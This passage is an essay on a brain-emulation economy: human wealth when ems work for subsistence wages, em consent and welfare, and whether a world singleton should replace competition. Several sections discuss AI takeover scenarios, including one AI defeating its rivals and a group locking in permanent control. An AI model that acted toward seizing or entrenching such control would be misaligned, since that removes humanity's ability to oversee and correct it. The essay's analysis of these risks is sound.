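Suppose courts protect every owner, no legislature cancels human property, and no group of workers manages to keep wages up. Humans would still lose their jobs, and most ems would still work for little more than their running costs. Who this harms depends on what the humans own and what the ems' lives are like.

### Wages and wealth

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says all humans must quickly retire in the em economy, but collectively they are rich and get richer fast. Humans can't live on a wage that only covers an em's hardware, so their income has to come from property. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson had earlier expected the wealth of people who owned real estate, or businesses that build and supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy.

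Even if humans gain collectively, many individuals could lose. In his 1994 article, Hanson says most humans would gain if they all held roughly the same mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if enough of the uploads' wages went to repay the loans. But most people's largest asset is their own ability to work, which uploads would make nearly worthless. Hanson suggests that people could protect themselves beforehand by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He warns that tax laws encourage people to put too much into their houses, and that some people who could diversify won't and will later ask politicians to fix their mistake.

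The loans also tie human wealth to em labour. In the earlier example of the contract lawyer, a copy who earns $2 an hour and spends $1 on staying alive pays the other dollar to her lender. If the lender is a fund owned by retired humans, they receive half her earnings until she has repaid the price of her brain. This arrangement involves no theft, and she may be glad to accept it.

Hanson expects humans who stay out of the copying race to leave a "rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining share of both wealth and population. Bryan Caplan objected to "marginalized" in a review for Econlib (2016), writing that nobody would call subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's housing and financial assets. His summary, in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing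 populations to become richer. Hanson agreed in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that humans could own most of the em world for a while and direct how it spends its spare resources, but he had chosen his words for audiences who mind that humans would no longer be at the centre of events.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts that humans who start out owning everything would lose power as the landed aristocracy did, even if the rule of law survives. Before the Industrial Revolution, that small class held almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents. The comparison is better evidence that humans would lose power than that they would become poor. A landowner whose estate doubles in value while the rest of the economy grows tenfold becomes richer but much less influential.

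### One year of monthly doubling

Hanson's working assumption in *The Age of Em* is that the economy doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times its original size after a year. Suppose humans own everything at the start, but their investments double only 0.9 times a month because newer firms that they don't own grow faster. Their assets would grow about 1,800-fold in the first year (10.8 doublings), but their share of all wealth would fall to about 44 per cent. After a second year their share would be 19 per cent, although no human would have become poorer in money terms.

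People who started with no assets still have none. Bostrom compares human workers in this position to horses, in a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted on the blog Afflictor. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after engines replaced them and owners sold many to meatpackers. Horses could not support themselves through other work, and they owned no capital to provide an income.

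At these growth rates, a person would need very little property to escape that fate. Suppose her living costs are $20,000 a year and she pays her bills at the end of each month. Her investments return 87 per cent a month, so about $1,900 would support her indefinitely, but $1,000 would run out in the second month. The table also shows what happens if her living costs double every month along with the economy, as they might if digital minds bid for the land that grows her food.

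| Savings at the start | Savings after a year, if living costs stay the same | When savings run out, if living costs double monthly |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | none | 2nd month |
| $10,000 | $14 million | 9th month |
| $100,000 | $175 million | 32nd month |
| $1,000,000 | $1.8 billion | 64th month |

In the last column, costs grow only slightly faster than investments, but everyone eventually runs out of money, and ten times as much money lasts less than three years longer. This is an extreme case, but $100,000 would still cover the one or two years that Hanson expects the em era to last.

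Caplan thinks the idea of an economy that doubles every month is far-fetched. He expects zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to prevent it, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson answers that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry.

If Caplan is right about growth but ems still push down wages, humans with small savings would be much worse off than Hanson expects. If investments grow at the same rate as the economy, a person needs $333,000 to receive $20,000 a year without using up her capital when growth is 6 per cent a year. At the 45 per cent a year in Hanson's older growth model, she needs $44,000. Hanson's forecast that most humans would live well therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, his most disputed estimate.

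### Bostrom's poor rentiers

Bostrom allows for a much poorer human future. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he writes that most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", or on state subsidies. Anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality would exist, but these people might not be able to afford them.

Katja Grace, who led the reading group, answered that this might happen but did not seem especially likely. She thinks humans would do quite well if they had some investments, if nobody took too much of their property through theft or artful manoeuvring, and if their population did not grow massively. Secure law would prevent the theft. Population growth would hardly matter in Hanson's em era, because assets nearly double every month and humans cannot have children that fast.

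Bostrom, however, describes a Malthusian state after the transition, when growth may have slowed. If investments then grew by 1 per cent a year and the human population by 2 per cent, average wealth per person would fall to 37 per cent of its initial level after a century, even if nobody wasted an inheritance. Hanson and Bostrom could therefore both be right, because humans could first become very rich and their descendants could later become poor.

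Helping humans who own nothing would be awkward because it would be unclear who counts as poor. Hanson suggested in 1994 that politicians could tax uploads and give the proceeds to those who lost out, but noted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. When Hughes demanded redistribution from rich to poor in their debate, Hanson asked which poor he meant. An upload clan might be very rich as a group while each member had almost nothing, and a human might have far more than any upload but less than she needed to live.

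*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that if fast-copying digital minds had an equal claim to a universal basic income, the equal payment would fall below what a human needs. A fund that tried to do the most good per dollar would favour the digital minds even more. In one of Hanson's examples, an upload costs $1 a year to run, so the $20,000 that keeps one human alive for a year could run 20,000 uploads.

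### An em's working life

The typical worker in *The Age of Em* is a workaholic who might work 12 hours of each subjective day, meaning a day as she experiences it. Hanson points out in his reply to Caplan that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or roughly 12 hours a day for six days.

Early factory workers were also cold, dirty and often ill, but Hanson says ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. He says most would work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in virtual places of spectacular comfort and beauty. In a passage Caplan quotes, he also argues that being poor would carry less shame than it does now because most other ems would be poor too.

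Participants in the reading group doubted how much these comforts would achieve. One thought the benefit of pleasant surroundings would soon reach a limit. Another argued that ems who cared about comfort would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. Hanson replied that an office could be luxurious without being distracting. Pleasant scenery costs little once designed, so it would probably survive competition, but leisure is much harder to protect because it uses computer time.

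An em's career could last a few subjective centuries. After that, Hanson expects her mind to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and she must end or retire. Retirement can be very cheap if she runs slowly, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to her speed. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander describes an em who costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved only $10. If she invests the $10 at 1 per cent a year and runs a thousand times more slowly, the interest covers her costs forever. She then experiences about one week every twenty years, so a war or a financial collapse a century away is about five weeks off for her.

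Most ems would never reach retirement, because most would be spurs, whose tasks often last only about a subjective hour. Ems would regard a spur's end as forgetting rather than death.

Alexander describes a way to combine these short lives with a feeling of constant leisure. One em takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them, and every copy remembers a life of nothing but holidays. If the original is awake for 16 hours, she and her copies together experience 16 hours of leisure and 24,000 hours of work each day.

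If asked in the morning, the copies would describe their lives in glowing terms. Hanson predicts that most ems will feel that it is good to be an em, and with such methods that could be true even if almost none of them were enjoying themselves. A better test would be how the copies feel while they work, which can't be inferred from their memories of the beach.

### Willing slaves and casual endings

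Starting from conditions like these, Bostrom worries in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* that artificial workers might be much like slaves without legally being slaves. He suggests that selection might make them enjoy it. It would often be convenient to copy an emulation and turn the copy off later, but turning it off would in a sense kill a person.

Bostrom allows that the workers could be happy, since selection would favour people who enjoy work, and many present sources of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone. But selection would stop favouring cheerfulness if it no longer improved an em's work.

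In the reading group, Hanson called it fanciful to think anyone would select people willing to donate everything to an employer, since ems near subsistence would have little to donate. A free em who earns $1 an hour and spends it all on hardware costs her employer as much as a slave with the same upkeep. Hanson denies that this makes her a slave, since the vast majority of humans who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves. Unlike a slave, she has the right to refuse a job or leave a bad employer. An em without savings would find that right hard to use, because she must keep paying for hardware after she quits.

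Caplan expects the law to deny ems even that right. He argues on Econlib that human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate, so most people, and the legal systems they run, would not treat ems as human. He predicts that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality, and asks why their creators wouldn't threaten them with pain. Free workers quit when mistreated, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and Caplan thinks fear motivated them powerfully.

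After reviewing the economic literature on slavery, Hanson reported in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that he still found no rationale for the claim that all ems would be fully slaves. Caplan said he had never claimed "all". Hanson does not rule slavery out, but he argues that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody would use torture to try to make such people more productive.

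Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, added that enslaved ems would be hard to supervise. If a human owner checked on her ems once a day, typical ems would go unsupervised for about three years of their own time, like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would need em managers, who would have their own reasons to treat other ems as people.

These replies make torture look unlikely in skilled jobs, but they are less effective against concerns about gentler kinds of control. Alexander points out that an employer might be able to adjust an em's brain so that her attention never drifts from the task, or control her reward centre directly. He considers that condition more abject than slavery. An em whose employer controls what she enjoys can be perfectly happy, so her happiness is very weak evidence that she is well treated. Hanson regards extreme submission as implausible,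 and his scenario allows only a limited set of useful tweaks. But employers would look early for a tweak that improved concentration.

Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace obsolete minds with newer ones very often. The replaced minds would be psychologically mature and capable of very long lives, but would live only briefly. If an early death is bad because of the life a person misses, each ending could be a large loss. If death is bad in itself, faster turnover means more of that harm per year of life lived. A spur who thinks of her ending as forgetting an afternoon disagrees with both views, and employers would have chosen her partly because she thinks this way.

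### Does the workers' consent settle it?

Hanson judges this world much more favorably than his critics do, though he describes his work as mainly forecasting. In his debate with Hughes, he says that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, just as he thinks it was good that people created him. A policy that raised upload wages a lot would prevent vast numbers of uploads from existing, which he counts against it, though not always decisively. Hughes replies that only existing people have rights, and that society should make future people as happy as possible but has no duty to bring them into existence.

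Hanson also asks readers not to judge too quickly. He compares people who reject an em future to parents who think of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war. He says such parents should first study the child's life, because patriotism may matter less to them than they supposed. Similarly, he wants readers to see the em era from its inhabitants' point of view, learn what they are proud of, and listen to what they would criticise in our era. If readers still want to disown these descendants, he "cannot confidently say" that those readers are wrong.

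This is good advice against squeamishness, but the ems whom readers would consult were selected for liking their jobs, so they were bound to approve. Alexander accepts that, on utilitarian grounds, it is hard to argue with a world where people work 18 hours a day and love it because competition selected them for loving it. He rejects that world anyway, comparing it to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a contented and engineered society, which also has full employment and plenty of food. He grants that his values are provincial and arbitrary but still wants to defend them.

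Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it is wrong to design digital minds to consent to an arrangement that favours humans. Many people would object if parents engineered a child's wishes in this way. They give two reasons why digital minds might be different. A programmer has to choose some set of preferences, because there is no natural default to leave alone. And a mind built from scratch might have no suppressed desires that conflict with the chosen ones.

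Neither reason works well for emulations, since each emulation begins as a copy of a particular human, with a default personality and possibly some buried wishes. But an employer who hires a willing person and copies her has not tampered with anyone's wishes. Her consent is as real as any worker's, at least until someone alters her. The remaining objection is that employers' needs decided which kind of person would exist a billion times over. She cannot complain that this made her worse off, because a different choice would have meant fewer copies of her, or none.

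Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that Caplan doesn't believe robots can be conscious. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that if simulated minds feel nothing, talk of their welfare is nonsense, and preferring trillions of them to humanity "could well be the greatest normative error ever made". In that case, an economy of em slaves would be a great outcome, because humans would be rich and there would be no victims. In a short verdict on Econlib, Caplan says that if ems are conscious, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish".

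Readers asked Caplan why a perfect copy of a human mind would lack something as central as consciousness. One argued that if threats of torture make ems work harder, it is reasonable to consider them conscious. Such a response suggests consciousness but doesn't prove it, since an em would act afraid whether or not it felt fear. Caplan's posts give no positive reason to believe that ems would feel nothing. If he is wrong, the number of victims could be enormous, so his doubt is a poor basis for allowing the treatment he predicts.

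### Counting welfare

People who agree that ems are conscious and on how good their lives are can still rank the same worlds differently. On a welfare scale where zero means a life no better than never existing, the total view ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people.

| World | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
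| 10 billion humans at 50, no ems | 500 billion | 50 |
| 10 billion humans at 60, 10 billion ems at 50 | 1,100 billion | 55 |
| 10 billion humans at 60, 1 trillion ems at 2 | 2,600 billion | 2.6 |

The total view ranks the third, crowded world highest, and the average view ranks it lowest. Hughes asked Hanson whether he accepted what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, much happier one. Hanson replied that it had never seemed repugnant to him.

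Each view has an implication its supporters may dislike. In the third world, every human is better off than in the first and every em is glad to exist, yet it is still worse on the average view. On the total view, the third world would be better than the first even if each em scored minus 0.05, because the humans' gains would outweigh a trillion lives slightly worse than nothing. Some philosophers therefore hold that avoiding bad lives matters more than creating good ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such views humans should make large sacrifices to prevent digital minds from suffering badly.

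The average view also depends on whether each spur counts as a separate life. If one em works for ten hours and gains 2 units of welfare, the average is 2. If ten spurs each work one of those hours and are just as happy, the total is still 2 but the average is 0.2. Someone who agrees with Hanson's ems that a spur's ending is only forgetting would count one life, so the average would stay at 2. Hanson himself leans towards treating most copies as separate people, because he expects them to diverge quickly.

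Shulman and Bostrom argue that such disagreements need not lead to a fight over resources. If digital minds could turn resources into happiness extremely efficiently, then on the total view, giving them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. An ordinary human might find this division at least 90 per cent as desirable as one that gave humans everything, because the economy would be so much larger than today's.

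In the one-year example, humans still own 44 per cent, thousands of times more than this compromise would leave them. The compromise does far more for digital minds than a larger share of wealth alone would, because it assumes that someone spends the digital minds' share on giving them good lives. But an em clan that spent more on its members' happiness than it gained from their better work would have to charge employers more than a rival clan that did not.

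## Would global coordination remove the harm?

A rule binding every em clan would let each one spend more on its members' happiness without losing work to rivals, but whoever enforced the rule might be dangerous. While many clans compete, each has to worry that a coalition willing to rob humans might rob it next. A single government over all the clans would not have that worry. The competition that keeps pay at subsistence therefore also makes it harder for clans to band together to rob humans, so anyone who wants to end it has to trust whatever replaces it.

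### Keeping strivers out, or changing what pays

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom supposes that competition will lead to one of his two bleak scenarios if nobody interferes. Some people may favor doing nothing because they feel that fitter minds deserve to inherit the world. He answers that if a plague killed every mammal, its success would not make the outcome good. Others may think that nobody can resist evolution, but he argues that people can change what it rewards if they act together, and only then.

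One option is to stop strivers from appearing at all. Software can prevent copying errors from producing them by checking that each copy of an upload matches the original before running it. But strivers can also appear without any error. An upload might become one by combining rented modules in a way nobody foresaw, by enhancing her memory and finding that her interests have changed, or simply by growing up. Preventing all of this might require banning experiment and reorganisation altogether, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some strivers already exist and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would reserve prevention for particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

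The other option is to change the conditions of success. Bostrom argues that this would not mean propping up the unfit, because laws and institutions already help determine who prospers. A ban on outsourcing mental functions would be simple but expensive, because it would also stop the outsourcing that saves the most. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Uploads would still outsource a task whenever the saving exceeded the tax.

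Eudaemonic agents do not need to win everywhere, because many of their competitors would be harmless or even useful to them. The policy only has to restrain competitors that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic life.

### Why one country cannot do it alone

The tax could be quite small. In the earlier example, the strivers' wealth doubles every month, while the leisure group's grows by 87 per cent (0.9 doublings). Suppose each group owns half of one country's wealth. If the country taxes the strivers' gains at about 7 per cent and gives the money to the leisure group, both groups' wealth grows by 93 per cent a month and their shares stay the same.

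A neighbouring country inhabited only by strivers grows by 100 per cent a month. If the two countries start equally rich, the neighbour is about 30 times richer after 100 months. Without the tax, the first country's own strivers would gradually take over and its growth would catch up with the neighbour's. The tax prevents this, so it also keeps the country behind.

This is why Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could sustain such a policy. The weak step in his argument is the inference that whoever falls behind will lose. A country with a thirtieth of its neighbour's wealth may still be growing richer every month, and its survival depends on whether the neighbour can take what it has.

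The conclusion also holds only if competition leads to one of the bad outcomes by default, and Bostrom says we don't know whether it does. Even if it does, he considers which policies make sense now a separate question, and he is not recommending that anyone start building a world government.

He also thinks a singleton would not have to run people's lives. It could be a minimal legal order that enforces property rights, taxes a few activities and forbids the creation of the most dangerous kinds of agent. It could tolerate experiments because it would keep the power to step in if one threatened its constitution. But even one ban on a type of digital mind could require as much surveillance as the worldwide limit on copying, which Hanson thought would be very hard to enforce.

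Distance makes enforcement harder still. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give its space colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Better technology would allow stricter checks, so the chance of defection would approach zero, but the total number of defections would depend on how fast it fell. If 1 per cent of lineages defected in the first generation and the rate then halved every generation, about 2 per cent would eventually defect. Out of a million lineages, that is about 20,000, and any that put all their resources into expansion could outrun the loyal ones. A singleton would therefore need near-perfect checks before it let colonists leave, which is presumably why he suggests it could postpone widespread space settlement.

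### What rivalry protects against

Shulman claims that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. He concludes that this would lower the risk that unrestrained competition will remove happiness, humour and consciousness from the world, but raise the risk that a group with objectionable values will take permanent control of everything.

Shulman adds a reason against delaying unification. An alteration to an emulation's software might raise output slightly but risk changing her values or driving her mad. A clan that refuses it could fall below subsistence, so competition may force every clan to accept the risk. By the time such clans formed a singleton, they might retain little that humans would recognise as worth protecting. He therefore suggests shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and upbringing, so that any singleton they later build has better values.

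Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that rival countries can limit a tyranny. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to committed successors. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their commitment. Caplan therefore sees great danger in political movement towards world government and in any technology that solves the succession problem. Emulation might solve that problem completely, since a dictator who can restore himself from a saved copy needs no successor.

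Bostrom ends his essay with a similar warning, that a singleton could reduce some risks but make an oppressive regime more likely to become global and permanent. How much this should count against a singleton depends partly on how bad such a regime would be. Suppose a good future scores 100 and a society without consciousness scores 0, and competition has a 70 per cent chance of producing a society without consciousness and otherwise leads to the good future. If permanent tyranny also scores 0, a singleton has the higher expected score as long as its chance of becoming a tyranny is below 70 per cent. If tyranny scores minus 100, because its subjects suffer, that chance must be below 35 per cent.

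The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer rivalry among AIs. They imagine that each powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of being ruled by an AI that shares their values. If many survive, about a tenth will share those values, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They make an exception for persistent war among the AIs, in which humans could die as bystanders.

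Selection could undo this advantage. If looking after humans slows the growth of the friendly AIs' wealth by a tenth of a doubling a month, as leisure does in the earlier example, their share of all wealth falls from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent in 100 months. Having many powerful minds may therefore be safer for humans at first but not later.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers remedies besides a world government for what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years farming spread almost everywhere, though nobody had decided that it should.

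He argues that three conditions could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. A world government is the most obvious of these, but none has ever existed, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

His best example of multilateral coordination is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each licence holder drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next spot every day. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Emulations would find enforcement harder, because a clan could hide extra copies on a private computer, whereas anyone could see a boat in the wrong place.

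Countries also find it hard to make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory in that proportion. The stronger country can then use its new land to demand more. Assadi discusses having each side deposit money that it would lose by cheating, or having both sides build a machine to enforce the treaty. But he also describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could accept an object that contained very little fissile material. Rivals who build an enforcement machine together have to worry that one of them will hide a similar flaw in it.

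Assadi's view is closer to Bostrom's than it looks, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Assadi defines a world government by its monopoly on force, so he would class some of the same alliances as multilateral coordination. The real difference is that Assadi adds defence, which requires no agreement.

Assadi combines the conditions into a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future:

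P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Someone who puts each of these at 50 per cent should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. Three equal probabilities would have to be about 21 per cent each to bring this minimum below 1 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. But the formula assumes that competition always produces an evolutionary future when all three conditions are absent, and that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled AIs first. It also does not give the probability of a bad future, and Assadi leaves open how good an unchosen future would be.

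### Safety behind a strong defence

Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept a way of life that farmers had displaced on the continents. They had no treaty with the farmers and produced less food from the same amount of land, but the sea gave them such a strong defensive advantage that they could ignore the competition. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders as a possible example.

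Defence can work even against a far richer rival. After 200 months, the leisure group in the earlier example holds a thousandth of all wealth, and its rival holds the rest. Suppose the group spends a tenth of its wealth on defence, and an attacker must spend more than ten dollars to overcome each dollar of defence. Conquest then costs more than everything the group owns, so a rival who wants only that wealth has no reason to attack.

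This fills the gap in Bostrom's argument. A well-defended country could tax its own strivers, grow more slowly than its neighbours and still survive. But its neighbours would take most of the unclaimed resources, which Bostrom would still call a disaster, and the country could do nothing for ems working for subsistence elsewhere.

Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies permanently, but that is tens of billions of years away. He also considers groups that compete as hard as any other until they are safe and only then live as they prefer. They would have to put off what they want for a very long time, and their preferences would have to survive the competition, in which a group that forgot its original purpose would do just as well.

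Digital minds run on computers, and defenders may have little advantage in computer security. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that when both sides invest little, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, and the defender is unlikely to have found and fixed the same one. Defenders do better once they invest enough to find nearly all the flaws.

Timing matters too. In the simplest version of their model, a second AI survives if

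attack time > lag time + defence time

The lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. If the lag is 15 days and the second AI needs 3 days to build a defence, it survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare but not one that takes 6. Strong defences would therefore protect only societies that had time to build them.

### One set of rights for each copy family

A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed that the law treat an original and all her copies as one "citizen unit". A unit with a billion members would have the same votes, basic income and protected autonomy as a unit with one. Each unit would support its own members and govern itself however it liked.

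Suppose the basic income is $20,000 a year. If an accountant makes 999 copies of herself, she and her copies split that income and get $20 each, while her neighbours lose nothing. The proposal therefore avoids the bankruptcy that Bostrom predicts if every new copy can claim its own income. It also stops a clan from winning elections by multiplying. If the payment is a constant fraction of the economy, as the participant suggested it might be, a family that never copies itself can keep up with economic growth without working harder.

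The proposal does not stop wages from falling, because a copy who can earn her own running costs is still worth making. It also leaves most ems in the most crowded families. If 99 families have ten members each and one has 100,000, about 99 per cent of all ems belong to the crowded family. The families that limit their copying are secure, with $2,000 a year for each member, but each member of the crowded family receives 20 cents, so the typical em is still poor.

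Other participants asked when a copy should be able to leave her family. A new copy is identical to the original, but after many years she may be more like a grown child. If she can leave at will and claim a full set of rights, clans can gain votes and income by copying after all, but if she can never leave, her family can treat her as it pleases. The proposer suggested a yearly quota of new families, tied to economic growth, and an agency like child protective services to rescue members from abuse. A critic replied that if a family may delete its members, it is hard to explain why it may not threaten them with deletion.

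Another critic argued that families devoted to work and competition would try to take other families' resources by force, hacking, persuasion or politics. The proposer was assuming a monopoly of power that prevented crimes between families. The critic answered that this assumption would make any system feasible, and that asking where the monopoly comes from leads back to a singleton.

An ordinary national government could fill this role within its own borders. But it would have to tax productive families to pay the others, so its economy would grow more slowly than that of a country that didn't. A singleton or a country with strong defences could therefore adopt the proposal, but the proposal can't replace either of them.

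### Would selection resume inside a singleton?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on what powerful AIs would come to want, argues that competition favours minds that value intelligence itself. It argues that a singleton would still face this pressure after defeating every rival, because it would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. The essay is mainly about AIs with trivial fixed goals, such as making paperclips, but the argument also applies to a singleton meant to protect music and friendship. If that singleton governed badly enough to break up, its parts would start competing again.

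A singleton only has to govern well enough to survive, whereas a clan in a competitive market has to match its best rivals. If governing takes a fifth of a singleton's resources, it can use the rest for anything, because there is no leaner competitor to displace it. Assadi notes that the whole problem would return each time the singleton met another civilisation.

Selection among the singleton's own citizens is a more direct threat. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on evolution, gives a rough condition for when selection can act on a difference in fitness:

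|s| × N ≥ 1

Chance outweighs a difference in fitness, s, when s is smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective size of the population. Among 1,000 minds, this covers any advantage smaller than 0.1 per cent. Among a trillion, selection can act on an advantage of one part in a trillion, so no tax could be exact enough to cancel every advantage.

However, very small advantages take a long time to matter. Suppose a generation of copies lasts a month and strivers start at 0.1 per cent of the population. They would reach half the population in about 58 years with an advantage of 1 per cent per generation, but would need more than half a million years with an advantage of one part in a million. A singleton that still wanted to correct such a slow drift could do so long before then by counting its citizens and adjusting its taxes.

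Robin Hanson doubts that large institutions stay capable of such coordination. In *What Makes Stuff Rot?* he argues that global institutions face little outside competition, so most of the pressure to improve must come from within. If they suppress dissent, they may last a very long time while decaying. *Will World Government Rot?* cites the repeated fall of empires and the example of nuclear power, where he says strong regulation greatly raised costs. In *Our Eight Great Contests* he says that farming-era empires apparently often fell because their norms and status markers decayed from within. People inside an empire still competed for rank, and could weaken the empire by doing what raised their own rank.

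These empires are an imperfect guide because they had foreign enemies and their officials grew old and died. A singleton staffed by emulations could restore its officials from saved copies whenever their values began to drift. Bostrom wrote that a singleton must regulate its own affairs to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution.

However, the same methods would also preserve bad values. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about an effective world government with the wrong goals, though decay might eventually bring such a government down. *The Choice Transition* (2024) describes how a group with enough foresight and influence could shape every later force in the world without controlling everything. It predicts that this change would probably never be reversed and might go very well or very poorly. If officials restored from saved copies had misjudged what was worth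 protecting, they would keep making the same mistake, and no independent society would be left to show them an alternative.
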